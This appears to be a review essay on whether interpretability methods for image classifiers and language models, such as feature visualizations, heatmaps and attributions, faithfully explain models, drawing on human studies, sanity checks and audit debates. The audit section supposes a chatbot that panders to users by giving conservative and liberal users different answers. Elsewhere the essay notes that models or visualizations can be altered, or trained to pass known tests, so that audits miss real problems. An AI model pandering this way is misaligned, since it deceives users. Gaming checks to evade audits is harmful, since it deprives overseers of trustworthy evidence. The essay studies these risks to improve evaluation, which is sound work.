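Geirhos and colleagues found a hint that simpler units are easier to interpret, though they regard the evidence as preliminary. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they started with strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction as the search proceeded. People tended to understand a unit better when its gradient turned less in the first steps (a correlation of −0.36). But the straightness of the whole search path showed no relationship to how well people understood the unit.

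Proponents of feature visualization also reply that they never recommended using optimized pictures alone. *Curve Detectors*, which covers the units that Olah and colleagues studied most closely, also classifies photographs by how strongly they activate the detectors. Edges and angles activated them weakly, which fits the algorithm that the network uses to detect curves. This kind of evidence would distinguish x from x²⁰, because it covers the middle of the range as well as the top. But researchers have studied few units this closely.

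Geirhos and colleagues also recommend adding photographs. They still consider feature visualization suitable for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it. For example, synthesized pictures suggested that adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale would make the network label it "great white shark", and edited photographs confirmed this. Auditors need to be more careful, because someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualizations change but its accuracy barely does.

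### Can people predict what activates a unit?

Experiments with people avoid the worst-case problem by testing real units. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran one in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed participants nine images that strongly activated a channel in InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. These reference images were either all synthesized or all photographs. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's range, and had to choose the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

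In the first experiment, 10 participants answered correctly 82 percent of the time with synthesized images and 92 percent of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple comparison. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images, they did little better than chance.

A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people. It also tested simpler displays. When participants saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they were right 73 percent of the time if the image was a photograph and about 64 percent if it was synthesized. In the first experiment, participants did only slightly better on channels that researchers had picked out as interpretable than on random ones. This comparison is relevant because critics often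 suspect that papers show only the best visualizations.

Photographs have an advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is fair when the question is about ordinary images, but it doesn't address the argument that synthesized images separate what causes a unit to activate from what only correlates with its activation.

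The same group (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues) tested this argument in the 2021 paper *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, covering part of each copy with a plain square. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If a visualization shows that a unit depends on a dog's eyes and not its whole face, it should help people choose correctly.

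| Reference images | Online workers, % correct | Two experts, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized images | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Both | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

The paper's abstract gives 68 percent for synthesized images, which doesn't change the conclusion that all the displays helped a little and synthesized images had no significant advantage over the others. Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well, which makes the improvement over no references less impressive. For example, always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible was right 63 percent of the time.

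The 90-pixel-wide square may have been too large for this purpose, since it could easily cover a dog's eyes and much of its face at once. Participants also tended to do better when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more, which suggests that some trials were hard regardless of what the reference images showed. The experiment therefore does not support the claim that synthesized images isolate causes, but a finer test might still find an advantage.

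*Feature Accentuation* reports a test with unusual photographs, which activated a unit strongly but which the network represented differently from the unit's top photographs. Participants chose which of two similar photographs would also activate the unit. They were right 58.4 percent of the time with accentuated images, 55.9 percent with top photographs from the dataset and 50.3 percent with no explanation. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for accentuation, but the 2.5-point gap over dataset photographs is small, and each average has a standard error of about 5 points. The low scores suggest that neither kind of image helps much when a unit responds for an unusual reason.

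### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

All these doubts might apply only to InceptionV1, which is small and old. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 online workers. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

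With photographs as references, people scored about 80 percent on every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. One reason to expect better results from the larger networks was that they have more units, so they might not need to fit several features into each one.

Synthesized images helped less than photographs wherever the researchers tested both. They worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one. The researchers did not synthesize images for the vision transformers because they thought no existing method was suitable.

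A small change to the task produced the more important finding for ordinary images. Originally, people chose between photographs from the two extremes of a unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced these with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and fell close to chance when the references were synthesized images.

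A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more than almost all other photographs do. If a visualization hardly helps people recognize such a photograph, they are unlikely to learn much from it about how the unit responds to typical ones. This is probably the strongest evidence that the pictures in papers show only a unit's most extreme behaviour.

One could object that the less extreme photographs activate the unit for a different reason, which its top images could not be expected to show. The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, and took this as a sign that the unit was doing the same thing throughout. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts could also have a smooth range of activations. Even if the objection is correct, the picture is no better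 a guide to the unit.

### Removing the process of elimination

The scores from this kind of task may be too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that participants could use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. If those images all show corn, for example, participants can guess that the photograph of corn is wrong without knowing what the unit detects.

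To test this, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range. These photographs reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects, so people should have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer.

The new baselines reverse the order of the two networks. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the transformer, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer is between 26 and 27 points above its own. Small differences between networks in the 2023 study therefore mean little.

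The advantage of photographs over synthesized images looks more secure, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when participants saw only strongly activating images. Those participants could not have used this kind of elimination, which requires weakly activating images.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They studied features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), rather than neurons, in six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw an image synthesized with MACO, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps from RISE, the random-mask method, showing where the feature was active. In one task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words.

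The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. A feature that is active almost everywhere is easy to hit by luck, so they adjusted the score. If p is the share of the heatmap's pixels that the clicked pixel equals or exceeds, and p_μ is the corresponding share for the average activation, a click above the average scores

s = 0.5 + 0.5·(p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ)

Suppose the average activation is higher than the activation at 60 percent of the pixels, and someone clicks on a pixel whose activation is higher than at 80 percent of them. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.75. A click on a pixel with exactly the average activation scores 0.5, which counts as chance.

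They scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the match, as measured by CLIP, between a description and the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The results come from 377 participants.

| Model | Training | Location score (chance is 50) | Plausibility (chance is 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence, out of 5 |
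|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People could locate features from all six models much better than chance, which is more encouraging than the 2023 results. The four models at the bottom of the table are foundation models, which many applications build on. All four scored lower than ViT-B, an older model of similar size, on the location task and on both measures of the descriptions. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but were worst at locating them and agreed least when describing them, so a feature may seem easier to interpret than it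 is.

Features that were active in small, concentrated areas tended to be easier to understand. Across the six models, this concentration correlated at 0.91 with the location score. Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs its tasks, but six models are too few to establish that. Interpretability's correlations with accuracy at labelling image regions ranged from −0.54 to −0.77, so they could easily have missed a real trade-off.

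The scores depend on other models and methods as well as on people. RISE's heatmaps only approximate where a feature is active, and CLIP was both one of the six models and a judge of the descriptions. The researchers repeated the scoring with another heatmap method and with six other judges, and the results were broadly similar.

These experiments can't show whether the synthesized images helped, because every participant also saw photographs and heatmaps. The location task also tests only whether people can tell where a feature is active, so someone could do well at it and still be unable to predict which photographs activate the feature.

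### What would settle the question

A better experiment would use randomly chosen neurons and SAE features, and ask people to rank photographs from each unit's whole activation range by how strongly they activate it. One group would see synthesized images, another example photographs, a third both, and a fourth uninformative images like those Colin and colleagues used as a control. If synthesized images helped people rank moderately activating photographs better than the uninformative images did, they would show something about the unit's ordinary behaviour. If people who saw both kinds did no better than those who saw only example photographs, the synthesized images would add nothing to the prediction.

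Even this experiment could not test the main advantage that proponents claim for optimization, which is that it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause. If wolves almost always appear with snow, someone who thinks a wolf detector responds to snow will predict its activation on ordinary photographs about as well as someone who knows it responds to wolves. The mistake affects predictions only when a photograph shows one without the other. A fair test of causes therefore needs edited photographs, such as a wolf on grass or a dog's face without its eyes, and more precise changes than a 90-pixel square.

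Researchers could also repeat the layer-by-layer comparison on hidden units, newer networks and newer visualization methods. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout. Researchers could measure how a unit's activation changes across many photographs, between those that activate it least and those that activate it most, to find out how often real units behave like the theorem's counterexamples.

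These tests don't look prohibitively expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 with their method would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Testing several levels of activation would cost more, but a random sample of units would be enough to answer the general question.

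## Does an explanation of one decision report what the model used?

A heatmap that highlights a dog's face doesn't by itself show that the classifier recognized the dog by its face, because a program that ignored the classifier and highlighted faces would produce the same heatmap.

Nobody knows in advance what a real network used, so researchers cannot check an explanation against a known answer. Instead, they have damaged the network to see whether the heatmap changes, deleted the highlighted pixels to see whether they mattered, and trained networks to rely on a shortcut that the researchers chose. Other papers have published replies to each of these tests.

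### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random numbers, block by block from the output down to the input, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. They did the same with smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and items of clothing. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, which left no real relationship between pictures and labels to learn, and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95 percent of the labels.

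Gradient heatmaps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients, gave almost the same heatmaps in the first test even when every weight was random. So did its combination with Grad-CAM. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, although the pattern of positive and negative scores bore no resemblance to the original. The outline remained partly because both methods give black pixels a score of 0 whatever the weights are. For a white digit on a black background, even random gradients produce a picture of the digit.

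In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that guided backpropagation may have failed because of the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so heatmaps for a trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight it. They designed tasks where the correct heatmaps for the two networks would differ. In one, they put a photograph from one group of classes, such as espresso, next to one from another group, such as baboon, and trained a network to name only the first. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

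Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed a conflict between tests. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do poorly when researchers randomize the network. But when researchers instead blur the highlighted regions and measure the effect on the output, both methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues blame the randomization test. Its usual measure of similarity between heatmaps A and B includes the factor

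(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance near 0, so they count as very different and pass with an excellent score.

Binder and colleagues also point out that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for much of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark before and after randomization. When they randomized one layer of ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip layers, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should not have changed much either.

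Binder and several co-authors developed LRP, so they have a stake in the outcome, but their argument is sound within its limits. It shows that noise can pass the test and that a faithful method's heatmaps may change only modestly. It does not explain why guided backpropagation's heatmaps stay the same when every layer is random and nothing the network learned is left. Yona and Greenfeld show that guided backpropagation can respond to training on some tasks, but its heatmap of an ordinary photograph would look the same for a randomized network. The test can therefore disqualify a method for a particular task, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

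### Deleting pixels and retraining

A more direct approach is to delete the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. As with occlusion, however, the accuracy may fall only because the damaged photographs are unlike those the classifier was trained on.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but new copies trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar damage rather than from missing information.

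Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test photograph and trains five new networks from scratch. A better heatmap should leave the new networks with lower accuracy. The results after deleting 90 percent of the pixels were as follows:

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy of the new networks, % |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 |
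| Gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.41 |

The three standard methods did worse than random deletion, partly because ranking pixels from highest to lowest score puts those with strongly negative scores last, even if the network depends on them. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores to remove their signs, the same methods did slightly better than random. VarGrad, which did far better, computes gradients for several noisy copies of a photograph and scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies.

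Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps explain the original network, not the new ones. This matters when the input contains the same information twice. If x1 and x2 are always equal and the original network used only x1, an explanation that marks x1 is correct. But after x1 is deleted, a new network can learn to use x2, so accuracy does not fall and the correct explanation gets a bad score. Testing several levels of deletion helps, because accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy of the information is deleted.

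A heatmap can also score well without telling us anything about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by blurring heatmaps. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it cannot add information about it. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three sets of images and nine kinds of heatmap or control. It did the same in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant meant to remove other sources of error.

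The shape of the deleted area seems to be the reason. On a collection of bird photographs, deleting a random 90 percent of the pixels left a retrained network with 62 percent accuracy, while deleting a single random rectangle of the same area left it with 5 percent. Scattered deletions leave neighbouring pixels in place, and these carry much the same information as the deleted ones.

This casts doubt on VarGrad's result, which was to bring accuracy down to 9 percent on another collection of bird photographs. A random rectangle did about as well without using any network, although the two experiments are not directly comparable. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad tends to delete whole objects, while the weaker methods scatter their deletions.

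### Planting a shortcut

If researchers train a network to rely on something they chose, they know what a correct explanation should show. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) found that some heatmaps and influence functions could reveal a planted shortcut to people who already knew what it was. But an engineer checking a hospital's X-ray classifier doesn't know what to look for.

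Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder case. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they took images that it had assigned to other classes, added the shortcut, and calculated

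spurious score = (images that switch to the shortcut's class) / (all images tested)

A network counted as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

The similarity measure used to compare heatmaps gives identical pictures a score of 1 and unrelated ones a score close to 0. If a network relies on the tag, the ideal heatmap highlights only the tag. On hand X-rays containing the tag, heatmaps from four gradient-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against this ideal, so they revealed the shortcut to someone looking for it. They were much less successful at revealing the blurred background.

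The heatmaps also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal. For dog photographs, gradient heatmaps from the normal networks matched the "only the tag" picture slightly better (0.76) than those from networks that relied on the tag (0.71). These methods highlight the tag regardless, perhaps because it has sharp edges. A bright patch over a hospital tag is therefore not enough to show that the network relies on it.

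The researchers compared the heatmaps that the two kinds of network produced for untagged images, to simulate an engineer who doesn't know about the tag. They concluded that the heatmaps would not alert anyone to the problem. Their numbers support this less clearly than their other findings, because the similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. The two kinds of network did produce different heatmaps, but a person looking at one of them could not tell that the difference meant a shortcut.

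Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether a machine could use such differences. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, and used explanations from 70 of each to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. They tested it on the remaining 60 networks. On a dataset of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time with heatmaps and 80 to 89 percent with influential training examples, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It also did well on images that belonged to the shortcut's class but did not contain the shortcut.

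So explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut that people often can't see. But the second classifier learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect, which is much more help than an engineer would have. The experiment doesn't show that it would recognize a new kind of shortcut.

### What people do with explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a random half about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

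| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (sensitivity to concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the classifier that used a shortcut. TCAV can reveal a shortcut directly, but only if the user thinks to name it as a concept.

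The explanations were still of some use to people without a warning, though far from enough for them to find the defect. Their median rating of the faulty classifier fell from 4 with no explanation to 3 with any of the three methods. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the rating of only the faulty classifier. Influential images also lowered the rating of the normal classifier, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general.

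These results look worse than those of Ribeiro and colleagues. After seeing LIME's explanations, most of their students noticed that a wolf classifier was using snow. But snow is familiar and takes up a large area, and many of the students had suspected it beforehand. A heatmap is most useful when the shortcut is visible in the photographs people happen to examine and they recognize it as suspicious.

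Larger studies of heatmaps found similar limits. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 people. The explanations increased people's trust even when the prediction was wrong, and did not help them reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested 1,150 people on three tasks: finding a classifier's bias, learning its strategy on images that non-experts find difficult, and understanding its errors. The heatmaps helped much more on some tasks than on others. Adebayo and colleagues mention a large 2021 study in which heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

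### Questions that complete attributions can't answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that some of these failures can occur even with good displays and attentive users. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity requires the scores for the sum of two functions to equal the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

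The toy network shows how the proof works. With a black baseline, both methods give (1, 0, 0) for y = 2·h1 − h2 at the input (1, 1, 0). Now consider a second network:

y* = y + 5·x1 − 10·ReLU(x1 − 0.5)

The added part depends only on x1 and is 0 when x1 is either 0 or 1. Completeness therefore gives x1 a score of 0 for it, and by linearity, adding it leaves every score unchanged. So both methods also give (1, 0, 0) for y*. But lowering x1 from 1 to 0.9 lowers y from 1 to 0.8 and raises y* from 1 to 1.3.

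Someone who sees only the scores has to make the same prediction for both networks, and it will be wrong for one of them. Tossing a coin instead would give the right prediction half the time for each network. The theorem shows that no rule based on such scores can guarantee better results than guessing if the model could be any member of a rich enough class of functions, such as neural networks.

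The theorem applies to questions about how the model behaves near the input, such as:

- Would the output rise or fall if this feature changed a little?
- Does the output respond to this feature here at all, as it would if the feature were a shortcut?
- Which change would help a rejected applicant?

People often want a heatmap to answer these questions. Under the theorem, the scores can still correctly divide up the change from the baseline, which is what the methods calculate. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and does predict the effect of a small enough change.

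The theorem does not apply to direct testing, which queries the model instead of inferring its behaviour from a summary. To learn what happens at x1 = 0.9, an investigator can submit that input and read the output, and this single query distinguishes y from y*. Bilodeau and colleagues found that direct testing can outperform elaborate attribution methods once the question is precise. It requires many queries when the question covers many possible changes, especially if the output varies sharply between them.

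Like the theorem about feature visualization, this one describes the worst case and does not show how often training produces a network like y*.

### Why methods and measures disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. As in the toy network, methods can give different results even when every calculation is correct, because they measure different things.

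Measures of faithfulness disagree too, which makes them hard to use for choosing between explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a model with four features whose output is 20 when all of them are present. Deleting feature 1 alone lowers the output by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2, and feature 4 by 1. When only two features are present, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4.

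We can then evaluate three competing explanations with three common measures. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's score and the drop in output from deleting that feature. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the two top-scoring features remain. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two features are removed.

| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
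|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first, and infidelity and comprehensiveness put the three in opposite orders. None of the measures contains a mistake. Explanation A correctly predicts what happens when one feature is removed, but its top two features on their own produce almost no output.

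Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if its claims about the model are true, but someone first has to decide what a list of scores means. The scores could be meant to predict the effect of single deletions, to identify features that are enough to support the output, or to identify features that the output needs.

Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these with Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the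 credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, then correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. It therefore seems right to choose a method based on what the notice is for, which is also why a benchmark that ranks methods only by "faithfulness" is of limited use.

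### Building models that explain themselves

Cynthia Rudin goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), arguing that people should use models simple enough to read for important decisions based on records such as age and past convictions. She reasons that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. One readable model, a short list of rules, predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

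The usual objection is that simple models can't do everything. For example, nobody has a short list of rules that recognizes dog breeds or writes an essay. Samek and colleagues defend explaining a finished model partly because researchers can then choose whichever model performs best. They note that scientists who prefer linear models for their readability often lose accuracy. Rudin's case for simple models is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, where they often do as well as complex ones.

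Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried to extend the idea to language models. They work at Guide Labs, a company whose team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the randomization and shortcut studies. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights. Most of it is an ordinary transformer, but its activations pass through a layer of labelled concepts before they affect the output. In simplified form, the score of a possible next token t is

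score(t) = Σ cₖ·wₖₜ + r(t)

where cₖ is the activation of concept k, wₖₜ is that concept's weight for the token, and r(t) is the part that no label covers. Suppose the token "Paris" has a score of 9, of which 5 comes from a concept for France, 3 from a concept for capital cities and 1 from the unlabelled part. Switching off the France concept then lowers the score by exactly 5. No separate attribution method has to estimate this, because the model calculates its output by adding up these contributions.

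The design also lets an investigator hide part of a prompt without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it was trained to fill in hidden tokens.

Much of the work is in the preparation. Guide Labs had to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts and train a program that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. The concept layer makes up 4 percent of the model's weights, and the researchers calculate that this would fall below 1 percent in the largest models. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10 percent of that of open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the gap does not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance.

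Their scaling experiments are more informative. They trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, varying the amount of computation by a factor of about 1,000. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and relied less on the unlabelled part. This is evidence against the common assumption that interpretability requires giving up more performance as models improve, although the project's largest model is far smaller than the leading ones.

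However, the exact sum makes Steerling-8B's explanation faithful by construction only for the last step. The transformer that produces the concept activations is as hard to follow as any other, and explaining it still depends on methods whose reliability is disputed. If a concept labelled "medical advice" is active, the sum shows how the concept affected the output, but not whether the transformer activated it for a good reason. The label may also be too broad or slightly wrong, as labels for sparse autoencoder features often are.

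### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would plant many different shortcuts in realistic networks and give the networks to people who do not know which ones contain a shortcut. Some people would see heatmaps or other explanations, some would see only predictions, and some could submit edited inputs. Everyone would try to name the shortcut and predict how the network would respond to new images with and without it. The test would also need normal networks, to show whether a method leads people to report shortcuts that aren't there.

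Explanations would add something to direct testing if people who had them found more shortcuts than people who could only edit inputs for the same length of time. Otherwise, it would make sense to use a heatmap just to suggest which edit to try first. The evidence so far favours this more modest role, but none of the studies has compared the two approaches fairly.

Researchers could test Rudin's argument on models like Steerling-8B by planting the same shortcut in two language models, one with a concept layer and one without, trained with the same data and amount of computation. The concept library should have no label for the shortcut. If the concept layer still made the shortcut easier to find, Rudin's argument would have much stronger support in a field where nobody can write the model as a list of rules.

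## Does access to the internals produce better explanations?

Anyone who has a network's weights can also submit inputs and read the outputs, so internal access provides at least as much information as queries alone. People disagree about how much more it provides. The question matters because a company that shares its weights risks losing control of a valuable product, and it matters most to auditors, who usually examine other people's systems.

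An explanation could be "better" because it is closer to the network's computation, more useful to an investigator, or harder for a dishonest owner to fake. White-box methods could easily succeed on one of these criteria and fail on another.

### The argument over audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Auditors have to guess which ones are relevant and can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger, so finding no failures is weak evidence that none exist. A developer who knows the tests can also train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

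Internal access might provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to conservative and liberal users by giving them different answers. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to compare its answers to many pairs of prompts. Access to the activations also lets the auditor train a small classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the chatbot may not have registered the user's politics, in which case it can't act on them. But a simple classifier can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form. Even if the classifier succeeds, the auditor still doesn't know whether the chatbot uses the information.

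Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the model. They point out that the same training data, training procedure or architecture can lead to many different models, so none of these shows conclusively how the final model behaves. Queries test the model that people will actually use, which Cen and Alur compare to crash-testing a car. Queries are also easy to repeat and reveal few trade secrets, and the same test works on models with different designs.

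The weights also belong to the model that people will use, so the point about many possible models doesn't count against sharing them. Cen and Alur's case for stopping at queries rests mainly on cost and confidentiality, and they accept that queries are sometimes not enough, for example when a court needs to know what the developers intended. The two papers are therefore compatible, since Cen and Alur's sets a minimum level of access and the other explains why difficult audits need more. Neither paper shows how much more an auditor would find with the weights.

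### How close the explanation is to the computation

Queries can't always reveal how a network reaches its output. In the toy network, y = 2·h1 − h2, where h2 = ReLU(x2 − x3). Because ReLU(t) always equals t + ReLU(−t), a second network gives the same output on every input:

y = 2·h1 − x2 + x3 − ReLU(x3 − x2)

At (1, 1, 0), h2 has an activation of 1 in the original network, while its replacement in the second network has an activation of 0. No one can tell the two networks apart by querying them, but anyone who can read the activations can see the difference. Some white-box methods still fail to detect it. Integrated gradients, for example, gives both networks the same scores.

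Warnecke and colleagues tested three white-box and three black-box attribution methods on four networks that detect Android malware, malicious PDF files or vulnerable code. One of the black-box methods, LEMNA, resembles LIME but fits a mixture of linear models. To measure accuracy, they deleted the features that each method ranked highest and recorded how quickly the network's score for its original answer fell. They also checked how many of the top features stayed the same when they ran a method again. The averages over the four networks were:

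| Method | Access | Score during deletion (lower is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 0.431 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| LRP | White-box | 0.454 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| LIME | Black-box | 0.582 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Gradient | White-box | 0.600 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | Black-box | 0.702 | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP | Black-box | 0.823 | 0.28 | 4.8 |

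The times for the black-box methods don't include the queries, so the real gap in speed is larger. Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP for anyone who has the weights, and LIME for anyone who doesn't.

These results mostly favour white-box methods, though LIME did slightly better than the plain gradient on the deletion test. The perfect overlap between runs shows only that the white-box methods involve no randomness, and a method that always gave the same wrong answer would also score 1. LIME and LEMNA would probably have been more consistent between runs with more queries, since they used only 500 altered copies of each input and some of the Android apps had more than 500,000 features.

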